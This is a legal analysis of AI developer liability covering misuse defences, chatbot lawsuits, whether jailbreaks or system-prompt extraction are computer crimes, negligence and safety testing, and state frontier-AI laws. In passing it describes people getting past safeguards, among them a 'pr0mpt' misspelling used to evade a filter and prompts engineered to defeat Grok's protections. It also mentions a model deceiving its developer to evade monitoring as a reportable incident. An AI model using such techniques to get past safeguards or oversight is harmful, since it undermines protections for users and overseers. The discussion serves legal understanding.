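The verdict suggests that a jury can accept that a user misused a product and still hold its maker responsible. It is a weaker guide to chatbot cases, because a car is undoubtedly a product, the crash involved no question of free speech, and the victims were standing beside a road. The verdict may also be overturned. Judge Beth Bloom upheld it in February 2026, but Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in July. The Chamber and its allies object that the verdict would create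 a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Chatbot developers would benefit if that objection succeeded, since many of the safeguards that plaintiffs say they should have added were not standard at the time.

### When the user harms somebody else

The effect of a misuse defence depends partly on who is suing, as two lawsuits over the same deaths show. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. Both suits allege that ChatGPT fed his belief that people were conspiring against him. First County Bank sued in San Francisco on behalf of Adams's estate, and a federal suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, concerns Soelberg's estate (Courthouse News). In the federal case, OpenAI can argue that Soelberg's conduct should reduce or bar the award. In the San Francisco case, the jury could assign him most of the fault but could not hold his mother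 responsible for his misuse.

Blameless victims face a different obstacle, because people generally have no duty to prevent a stranger's crime. A widow is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company also invoked the First Amendment, but the widow argued in October 2026 that it does not shield OpenAI from the suit (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

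It is harder for a developer to argue that it didn't know about misuse when someone has reported the user. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes her claim that she gave OpenAI his name, described what he was doing and asked it to intervene. She points out that OpenAI's policies prohibited this use. The policies support her case because she says OpenAI knew he was breaking them and let him keep his access.

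OpenAI says it suspended his account on 8 April 2026, when it first learned of the situation. Doe sued the next day. Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to hand over the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order was a temporary measure to protect Doe, and Kahn did not decide whether OpenAI had been careless.

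On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also announced separate but coordinated cases against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the accusations resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta. A user's share of fault is likely to help OpenAI less in these cases, because when a state seeks penalties for a company's own business practices, there is no injured user's award to reduce.

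### Did the claimant trick the model?

Sometimes the developer accuses the claimant of misusing the model to produce its evidence. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and attached examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. OpenAI responded in February 2024 that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products", though it did not accuse the Times of breaking any anti-hacking law (Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024)). OpenAI said the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had used "deceptive prompts" that broke its terms. The Times answered that it had only typed in the first few words or sentences of its articles (IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025)).

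OpenAI's "hack" accusation contained a reasonable legal point. The Times cannot infringe its own copyright, so its experiments show what ChatGPT can reproduce but do not prove that ordinary users obtain the same text. This mattered for the contributory infringement claim, under which OpenAI would be liable for helping its users infringe.

In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let that claim proceed. He found that the examples, which filled hundreds of pages, together with allegations of "widely publicized" infringement by users, were sufficient for that stage of the case (Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets’ OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025)). He did not decide whether the prompts were deceptive. OpenAI can still argue at trial that normal people do not use ChatGPT this way, and its logs of user conversations would be better evidence on that than either side's description of the prompts.

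Google made a similar argument against Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who says its Bard chatbot falsely linked him to sexual assault and to a white supremacist. Dataconomy quotes Google as blaming his "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations" and reports its complaint that he had not given the exact prompts. That objection is fair because a false answer to a neutral question is much worse for Google than one Starbuck asked the chatbot to invent. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams nevertheless denied Google's motion to dismiss (Delaware Superior Court's *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026)). At that stage, a judge generally assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Google may still prove its account of the prompts later.

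A German court has gone further and ruled on who is responsible for a model's output. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs. OpenAI argued that its users produced the output and were responsible for it. The Munich Regional Court rejected this argument on 11 November 2025. In its press release, the court stressed that the prompts were simple and that OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models and was responsible for what they had memorised. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reproduces the press release in English.

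The court left developers one defence. According to BananaIP's summary of the judgment, the operator can lose control over the act of copying to a user who provokes the output, but not through simple prompts. Asking for a song's lyrics is a simple prompt, while feeding a model the opening of an article thousands of times until it continues correctly looks more like provocation. OpenAI's account of the Times's experiments might therefore fare better in Munich than its arguments about the lyrics did.

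The German test should not be applied to injury claims. The Munich court was deciding who had made a copy, which may be a determined user. An American jury in a product case would consider whether the developer should have expected determined users. The same jailbreak might therefore free a developer from copyright liability for an answer but leave it liable for an injury.

Even in copyright, a defence that users had provoked the outputs would not have cleared OpenAI of all liability, because the court also held that the memorised lyrics inside the model were unlawful copies (Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). The court granted GEMA an injunction, disclosure of information and damages, but dismissed a claim over the false attribution of altered lyrics (Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025)). The case is now before Munich's higher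 regional court, according to the summary in *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

### Suing the person who wrote the prompt

A developer can also sue the user. xAI has sued a man, alleging that he engineered prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards and generate child sexual abuse material. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user* reports that this is understood to be the first such case by an AI company. xAI bases its claim on its terms of service, so it does not have to show that the abuse was unforeseeable. Winning would not protect the company from victims' claims, because the developer may still have been expected to foresee the user's breach of contract.

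OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, went further and called a competitor's prompts cyberattacks. In February 2025, it sued Pathway Medical and its co-founder Louis Mullie for trying to extract its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. OpenEvidence listed several of Mullie's messages in its complaint, including one in which he asked about an antibiotic and then requested the "pr0mpt", with a zero in place of the "o".

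According to the law firm Steptoe, Pathway replied that the instructions could not be a trade secret if anyone could get them by asking. That argument seems too simple, because trade secret law can treat deception as an "improper means" of getting information, and a person who talks a receptionist into handing over a confidential file has also only asked for it. The misspelling suggests that Mullie was trying to get past a filter. But the law also requires a company to take reasonable steps to protect its secrets, and a company that puts valuable ones where a public chatbot can repeat them may not have done so.

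The court never decided between them. OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret and copyright claims but kept others, including breach of contract. In October 2025, it withdrew the whole case after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway. It said it would pursue the allegations in the Doximity case (Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025)). A similar suit against Veracity Health ended in a settlement.

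### Can a jailbreak be a computer crime?

OpenEvidence also sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking, and Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) disputed that claim. The Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. It also lets some victims sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000.

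The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database for money. He broke his department's rules, but he used his own valid login. The court held by six votes to three that a person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Using permitted access for a bad purpose is therefore not enough to exceed authorised access under the Act. Under the majority's test, liability depends on whether the gates are "up or down", but the court expressly left open whether a contract or policy can close a gate or whether only a technical barrier can.

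A person who jailbreaks a model from their own account resembles the defendant in Van Buren, because the developer lets them log in and send messages but forbids some purposes. A prosecutor could reply that a safety classifier is a technical barrier and that the user got around it. But the classifier controls which answers the model may give, and the model generates those answers on request rather than retrieving them from a restricted part of the computer. The better reading is that an ordinary jailbreak breaches the contract but does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, although no US court appears to have ruled on the question.

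Other uses of prompts come closer to unauthorised access. Extracting a hidden system prompt resembles opening a forbidden file, because the prompt is existing text that the operator means to keep from users. However, the operator has also given the model that text and let the public question it. The case for liability is much stronger if someone tricks a company's AI agent into revealing another customer's medical records, because those records are off limits however the intruder reaches them. Logging in with somebody else's credentials, or returning under a false name after a ban, could also count as unauthorised access regardless of the prompt.

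In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research, which should protect most people who test models for jailbreaks and report what they find. The policy does not bind private companies, so a developer that dislikes a researcher's results can still sue, and a claim for breach of contract would not depend on *Van Buren*.

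## When does safety testing show reasonable care in a lawsuit?

A claimant who defeats the misuse defence still has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable loss. These elements of negligence are much the same in English law. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, sees no conceptual reason not to apply them to harm from AI. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of injury claim that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States.

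Some negligence claims fail because the developer owed the plaintiff no duty of care, however badly it tested its AI. Negligence law mostly protects people against physical injury and property damage, so a customer who loses money to a fraudulent AI sales agent may have no negligence claim.

Testing matters most to whether the developer took enough care. That depends on what the developer knew when it released the model, what reasonable tests would have shown, and what it did about the results. Suppose a model tells a user to mix bleach with an acidic cleaner, and the gas injures them. If the developer never tested the model with questions about cleaning products, the jury has to decide whether a reasonable developer would have. The developer has a good defence if it found the problem, retrained the model and tested it again, but one unusual wording still produced the bad answer.

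No court appears to have decided yet whether a frontier developer tested a model well enough. Courts will probably have to decide this, because Ramakrishnan found that developers sued over their models' dangerous behaviour consistently claim to have taken reasonable precautions. None had argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

### How much testing is enough

The best-known way to judge whether a precaution was worth taking comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 a barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose in New York Harbor, ran into a tanker's propeller and sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had left 21 hours before it broke loose. Judge Learned Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours and had to bear part of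 the loss.

Hand put the owner's duty into a formula. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss, leaving out the precaution is careless when

B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so when lawyers apply the formula to an additional precaution, P is the amount by which that precaution would reduce the probability of harm.

Suppose a developer could run another round of red-teaming for $5 million before releasing a model. The model has a 2% chance of causing a $1 billion loss, and the extra round would cut that to 1%. This would save $10 million on average, so skipping the round is careless. If the round would cut the risk by only 0.3 percentage points, it would save $3 million on average, and the developer could reasonably skip it.

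A test lowers the risk only if it finds the flaw and the developer then fixes it. If the developer fixes whatever it finds, the answer depends on how likely the extra round is to find the flaw:

| Chance of finding the flaw | Risk removed | Average saving | Is it careless to skip a $5 million round? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point | $10 million | Yes |
| 25% | 0.5 points | $5 million | Break-even |
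| 15% | 0.3 points | $3 million | No |

The claimant's expert will put the chance above 25%, and the developer's expert below it. They can also disagree about the 2% and the $1 billion, since nobody has decades of accident statistics for frontier models, as insurers do for cars. The results of earlier rounds may be the best evidence available. If each of the last three rounds found a serious new flaw, a fourth would probably have found another. A fourth looks less useful if capable testers found no serious flaws in the last three.

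*Operational Agency* (2026) suggests that an AI system's own risk assessments could supply the probabilities and losses for the formula. That seems optimistic for rare disasters, because a model has no more accident data than its developer. But a claimant could ask why the company ignored a warning from its own system.

When Hand weighed the burden of keeping an attendant on a barge, he allowed for the attendant's need to go ashore, writing that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". The burden of testing a model includes the testers' fees, a delayed release and, if the test leads to stricter safeguards, the legitimate work that those safeguards block. Ramakrishnan considers such lost benefits a main reason to prefer negligence to stricter rules. A developer that had to pay for every harmful use of information about medicine doses would make its model refuse far too many harmless questions.

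Jurors rarely do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the same situation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars disagree about whether the formula defines negligence at all. The formula is mostly useful to lawyers and experts arguing about a particular safety test.

Skipping a worthwhile test doesn't make the developer liable unless the omission caused the harm. Under the usual standard, the claimant must show that the test would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Suppose the extra round of testing had a 40% chance of finding the flaw. Skipping it was careless, since 40% is well above the break-even point, but the claimant could still lose because the round would probably have missed the flaw.

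Thorough testing also doesn't justify releasing a model that the tests show to be too dangerous. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for frontier AI, argues that negligence law cannot deal with failures that no known precaution would have prevented, because the claimant cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan has the better legal argument, but few models will be as clearly unfit for release as a drug nobody should take. A jury would have to weigh a general-purpose model's risks against all its uses, and some judges may not allow a jury to decide that question.

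### Industry practice and government rules

Developers often defend their testing by pointing out that competitors test the same way. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar argument in the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), where tugboats without working radio receivers missed reports of a coming storm. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Hand still held these owners responsible. He wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

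Industry practice is still useful evidence, especially against a developer that does less than its competitors. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes red-teaming, risk analysis and outside audits as an emerging baseline for AI companies. A developer that released a frontier model without any red-teaming would find it very hard to explain why.

Hurwitz and Lu (2026) reviewed 107 reported cases in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, using ChatGPT to help analyse them and draft the article. They conclude that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive and that breaking one is rarely enough by itself to prove a claim. They also explain that AI developers may benefit less from following industry custom than, for example, ladder makers do, because courts respect custom largely as a reflection of what an industry has learned from past accidents, and AI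 companies have not had long to learn.

Doctors get more deference because courts generally judge them by accepted practice in their profession. Some scholars want a similar malpractice standard for AI developers, which would bring following common practice much closer to a full defence. The comparison with medicine is weak for now because the engineers who build frontier models, unlike doctors, don't need a licence that can be taken away.

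A developer's own promises can also raise the standard of care. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that when frontier companies publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to safety measures, they strengthen the case that reasonable care includes those measures. Hurwitz and Lu add that when a company departs from its own safety practice, this can be evidence of negligence if it increases the risk. They cite a 2006 Massachusetts case in which a truck backed into a police officer and killed him. The truck lacked the reversing alarm that company policy required. A developer that promises to test every major release and then releases one untested would face the same argument. Unfortunately, this may lead lawyers to advise companies to promise less.

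The date of a testing standard also matters, because testing methods for AI change within months. In one case that Hurwitz and Lu discuss, a court held that an engineering standard from 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. In another, a court let a claimant use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. A red-teaming method published after a model's release would therefore be weak evidence of what the model's developer should have known, but it might help show what the developer could have done.

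Similarly, courts often treat a breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, as Lawfare explains, but obeying the statute usually doesn't prove that the company was careful. Legislators set minimum standards, and they may never have considered the danger that hurt the claimant. One exception is *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which the Supreme Court blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety equipment. Some state statutes also give compliance extra weight.

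US frontier developers have few safety rules to comply with. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects courts to piece together a standard of care from industry practice, internal policies, voluntary frameworks and expert testimony. Government testing could be part of that evidence. If the government did test and approve Fable 5 before its release, as a person close to Anthropic said, the approval would help the company defend itself if a cyberattack victim sued, but a jury could still decide that the safeguards were too weak.

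### When a test proves what the developer knew

A company that relies on its tests to prove its care also has to explain what it learned from them. Ulmer and colleagues describe how claimants' lawyers use internal design debates, test data and early drafts of safety language to tell jurors a simple story in which the company knew the danger and "chose speed to market over safety". Adam Raine's parents make a similar accusation about the testing of GPT-4o.

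Knowledge of a danger can also lead to punitive damages, which a jury adds to the claimant's compensation to punish the defendant. In California, the claimant needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety. Conscious disregard is hard to prove without evidence that the company knew about the danger, and the company's own tests are often the best evidence of that.

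A company's safety tests can be used as evidence against it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages after a Ford Pinto caught fire in a rear-end collision. Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness of the fuel tank, and the company could have fixed it cheaply. Without those tests, the claimants might still have proved that the design was bad, but it would have been much harder to prove that Ford knew.

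Internal research played a similar part in a trial of Meta and YouTube. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found both companies negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. The claimant was a 20-year-old woman who had used the platforms compulsively as a child, according to *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) and other reports. Her lawyers drew on Project Myst, a Meta study that surveyed about 1,000 teenagers and their parents and found that parental supervision did little to limit compulsive use. The finding was awkward for Meta because the company had promoted parental controls as a way to keep teenagers safe.

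The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of it to Meta. It also found that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, the Daily Journal reports. A judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, and both companies had appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

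The verdict is weaker evidence about testing than the Pinto case. Jurors do not give reasons, and the trial lasted almost seven weeks, so nobody can say how much Project Myst contributed to the outcome. Meta was also studying people who already used its products, not testing a product before release. The closest equivalent at an AI company is data on its own users, such as OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning.

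Knowing about a risk is not negligent by itself. The Hand formula applies to fixes as well as tests, so a developer that declines to spend $50 million to remove a flaw with an expected cost of $1 million has behaved reasonably. The developer needs to record that decision when it makes it, because an explanation written after an injury will look like an excuse. Following recognised standards also helps. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts generally reject punitive damages when the defendant complied with such standards, though compliance seldom defeats the claim for compensation.

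### Claims where care is no defence

Even excellent testing does not protect a company from pure strict liability, which covers manufacturing defects, such as the heater's loose wire, and abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Neither category fits AI models well. A manufacturing defect is a fault in a particular item, whereas a flaw in a model normally appears in every copy. Courts generally apply the rule on dangerous activities to the people who carry them out, not to companies that sell them dangerous things.

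Weil and others want to extend strict liability to especially dangerous AI. Ramakrishnan objects that this would give a developer too little reason to be careful about a disaster large enough to bankrupt it. He invents a developer with $5 billion in assets that can choose between three safety programmes:

| Spending on safety | Chance of a $200 billion disaster | Expected harm to the public | Expected loss to the developer if it is always liable |
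|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

If the developer is always liable, the cheapest programme is best for its shareholders. It costs them $60 million in spending and expected losses, compared with $75 million and $205 million for the others. Under negligence, the developer pays nothing for a disaster if it took reasonable care. If a court would accept the $50 million programme as reasonable, that programme costs the company $50 million in total and becomes the best choice.

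Negligence loses this advantage if the court applies the Hand formula strictly. The $200 million programme costs $150 million more than the $50 million one and prevents a further $800 million of expected harm, so reasonable care would require it. But the developer would rather spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy. Negligence therefore gives better incentives than strict liability only when the required care costs less than the company stands to lose, and neither rule works well for the largest disasters.

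Testing matters more in claims about a product's design, though lawyers often call these strict liability too. Many courts use a risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks. Like the Hand formula, this test weighs the harm a precaution would prevent against its burden. Suppose a developer tested a stricter safety classifier before release, found that it stopped 80% of dangerous answers while blocking 1% more harmless requests, and chose not to use it. An injured person would use that result to prove that a safer design was available. If the classifier had blocked 30% more harmless requests, the developer would use the result to defend its choice.

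The developer can also rely on the state of the art, meaning what was technically possible when it released the model, rather than what competitors were doing. In *The T. J. Hooper*, the state of the art was ahead of custom because radios were available but few owners supplied them. A developer has a better defence if nobody yet knew how to build the safeguard the claimant proposes.

States disagree about how much of this evidence a jury may hear. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that juries in strict liability cases about design may not hear evidence that the product met industry standards or government regulations. The court reasoned that such evidence shifts jurors' attention from the product to the manufacturer's conduct. In a case like this, a developer could probably show how often its model gave dangerous answers, since that is a fact about the product,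 but not that it had followed an industry testing standard.

California is more receptive. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), its Supreme Court allowed evidence of industry custom for limited purposes, such as showing whether an alternative design was feasible. Under California's risk-utility test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer with no test results would struggle to prove this. But a claimant can also argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and careful testing does little to rebut that argument.

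### Does liability discourage testing?

Companies already have commercial reasons not to look too hard for dangers in their products, and Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits strengthens those reasons. Once a company has found a danger, it also has reason not to investigate further or tell anyone. He finds this especially worrying for frontier AI because the public depends on developers to discover most of the risks. In 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that company lawyers had edited or blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research. The alleged behaviour is the kind that worries Ramakrishnan, though fear of leaks may have mattered as much as fear of lawsuits.

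The usual argument is that failing to test is itself careless, because ignorance is no excuse if an ordinary test would have revealed the danger. *Operational Agency* argues that failing to look rigorously for jailbreaks would be strong evidence of a breach of duty.

This reply works for well-known dangers but is much less convincing for dangers nobody has thought of yet. Every frontier developer knows that people try to jailbreak models, so one that never tested for this would be in a worse position in court than one that found weaknesses and fixed them. But if a researcher proposes an unusual experiment that no other company runs, a claimant could hardly call the company careless for skipping it, while running it could leave a bad result in the company's files. Lawsuits may therefore encourage standard tests while discouraging the exploratory work that finds new risks.

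Punitive damages also give a company that already intends to release a model a reason to avoid learning more about it. A developer that fails to run a test will often have to pay only compensation, while one that runs it, sees the danger and releases the model anyway may have to pay punitive damages too. That difference is fair, since knowingly endangering people is worse than carelessness.

Ramakrishnan proposes a rule that would reduce the legal advantage of not testing. If a model behaved in a clearly unacceptable way, for example by encouraging a teenager to kill himself, the jury could infer negligence without further evidence. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Good test records could help it do so, but a developer that had avoided testing would have little evidence to present. The rule would help less with subtle harms, which a jury cannot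 recognise as a malfunction just by reading the conversation. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits cannot solve the problem alone and that government bodies or neutral experts should check developers' testing before anyone is hurt. A developer could then no longer protect itself by skipping a test that outsiders required.

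## Which statutes turn safety testing into a duty, a defence or a presumption?

California and New York require the largest developers to publish a plan for safety testing and follow it. Texas gives a defence to a company that finds its own violation by testing. Colorado passed a law presuming that a developer had taken reasonable care if it met the law's documentation and disclosure duties, but repealed it before it took effect. Injured people cannot sue under any of these state laws, whereas the EU's new Product Liability Directive exists mainly to help them claim compensation.

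| Law | What testing does for the developer | Enforcer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Duty to publish a framework and follow it | Attorney general | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same duty, with faster incident reports | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same duty, plus a yearly outside audit | Attorney general | Starts on 1 January 2027, but audits begin in 2028 |
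| Texas's AI governance act | Defence for violations found by testing | Attorney general | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado's SB 24-205 | Part of a presumption of reasonable care | Attorney general | Repealed before it took effect |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Evidence that a court can make the developer disclose | Injured people, in national courts | Covers products marketed from 9 December 2026 |

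### California's first attempt

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have given AI developers an explicit duty to take reasonable care to stop their models causing or enabling "critical harms", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The duty would have applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations.

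The bill also listed factors for judging that care: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with competitors' protocols, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. A court hearing a negligence claim would probably consider most of these anyway, but SB 1047 would have removed any doubt that the duty existed and allowed the attorney general to sue before anyone was hurt.

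Before training a model, developers would also have needed the ability to shut it down completely. The shutdown would have covered training runs and every copy under the developer's control, so it would not have affected weights that other people had downloaded.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of where people used them. This is a fair criticism of any size threshold, because a small model built for biology may be more dangerous than a large one that books restaurants. But the law he signed a year later uses the same computing threshold, so this was probably not the decisive objection. The later law differs mainly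 in having no duty of reasonable care and no shutdown requirement.

The shutdown idea came back in New York in September 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

### A duty to follow one's own plan

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts its heaviest duties on developers of frontier models whose corporate group earned more than $500 million in the previous year. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", which has to explain, among other things:

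- which capabilities the developer would treat as potentially catastrophic, and how it assesses them;
- how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before deciding to release a model;
- how it uses outside testers;
- how it protects unreleased weights from theft.

With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside involvement.

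The Act doesn't specify which tests to run or what counts as passing. It requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer that says it will have outsiders test every model must do so, but a promise of outside testing "where appropriate" commits it to very little. Because the penalty for not following the framework can reach $1 million per violation, a cautious lawyer might recommend a vague one. The Act partly counters this by making the framework public, so that customers and journalists can compare it with competitors' frameworks, and by banning materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

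The Act's operative sections let a court decide whether the developer kept to its own document, which may be a poor one. Brookings, a Washington think tank, goes further and argues that the Act's catastrophic-risk standard creates a duty of care that courts can evaluate. This overstates the text, because "due care" appears only in the legislature's introductory findings, which state that safety will partly depend on it.

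The Act also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Advice to one suicidal teenager falls far outside this definition. Help for a human hacker who directs each step probably falls outside it too, so the bypass behind the June 2026 export order was largely outside the Act.

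The Act excludes risks from information only if the public can already get that information from a source "other than a foundation model". Anthropic's argument that competitors' models could find the same flaws would therefore not have helped it under this exclusion.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. The exception is sensible because a developer that had to report every alarming test result to the state would have a reason to design gentler tests.

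New York's RAISE Act now copies most of these rules. The amendments that Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 dropped the original ban on some risky releases and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law firm Willkie (2025) put the earlier maximums at $10 million and $30 million.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) identifies the main remaining differences between New York's law and California's. Developers in New York have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, and the state's Department of Financial Services may write further rules "as needed". This power could matter more than the deadline, because the department might use it to specify what an adequate risk assessment contains. The department opened a registration portal for large developers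 on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Under both laws, developers report on themselves, an obvious weakness that Illinois has dealt with. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The framework and audit duties do not begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From then on, a court may have the auditor's finding on whether a developer ran the tests it had described.

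### What a victim can do with a breach

Only the attorney general can collect penalties under SB 53. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, notes that the RAISE Act expressly gives private parties no right to sue. The radio station Rewind 93.5 reports that Illinois lawmakers amended SB 315 so that it creates no such right either. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act both preserve people's rights under other laws, so a victim would sue for negligence and use the breach of the statute as evidence.

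That evidence could be unusually powerful in California, where section 669 of the Evidence Code presumes that a defendant was negligent if it broke a statute and the breach caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each model can help make nerve agents, skips the test to meet a launch date, and releases a model that helps somebody injure 60 people. The victims would ask the court to presume negligence, and the developer would have to justify its conduct.

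The developer would reply that SB 53 is a disclosure law and that the legislature left its enforcement to the attorney general. No court appears to have ruled on this argument yet. It would be fairly strong if the developer had only published a report late. It would be weaker if the developer had broken the duty to follow its framework, because that duty covers conduct as well as disclosure. The victims would still have to show that the skipped test would probably have prevented the attack.

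The RAISE Act also states that nothing in it stops a large developer from arguing that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. A developer accused of a breach can therefore still blame a user's misuse.

### The Texas defence

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act appears to reward testing generously. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the chapter that contains the Act's main rules, bars courts from holding a defendant liable if it discovered its violation through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing". The same protection applies if the defendant discovered the violation through other people's feedback or by following state guidelines.

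Lawyers disagree about another clause, which covers companies that follow a guide to generative AI risks from NIST, the US standards agency. The law firm Greenberg Traurig treats substantial compliance with the guide as a defence by itself. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* reads it as a condition on another defence, so a company must both have found the violation in its own review and have followed the guide. The text supports the narrower reading, because the clause is in a list of ways to discover a violation and ends with "an internal review process". A company that followed the guide but did not find the violation would have no defence under this clause.

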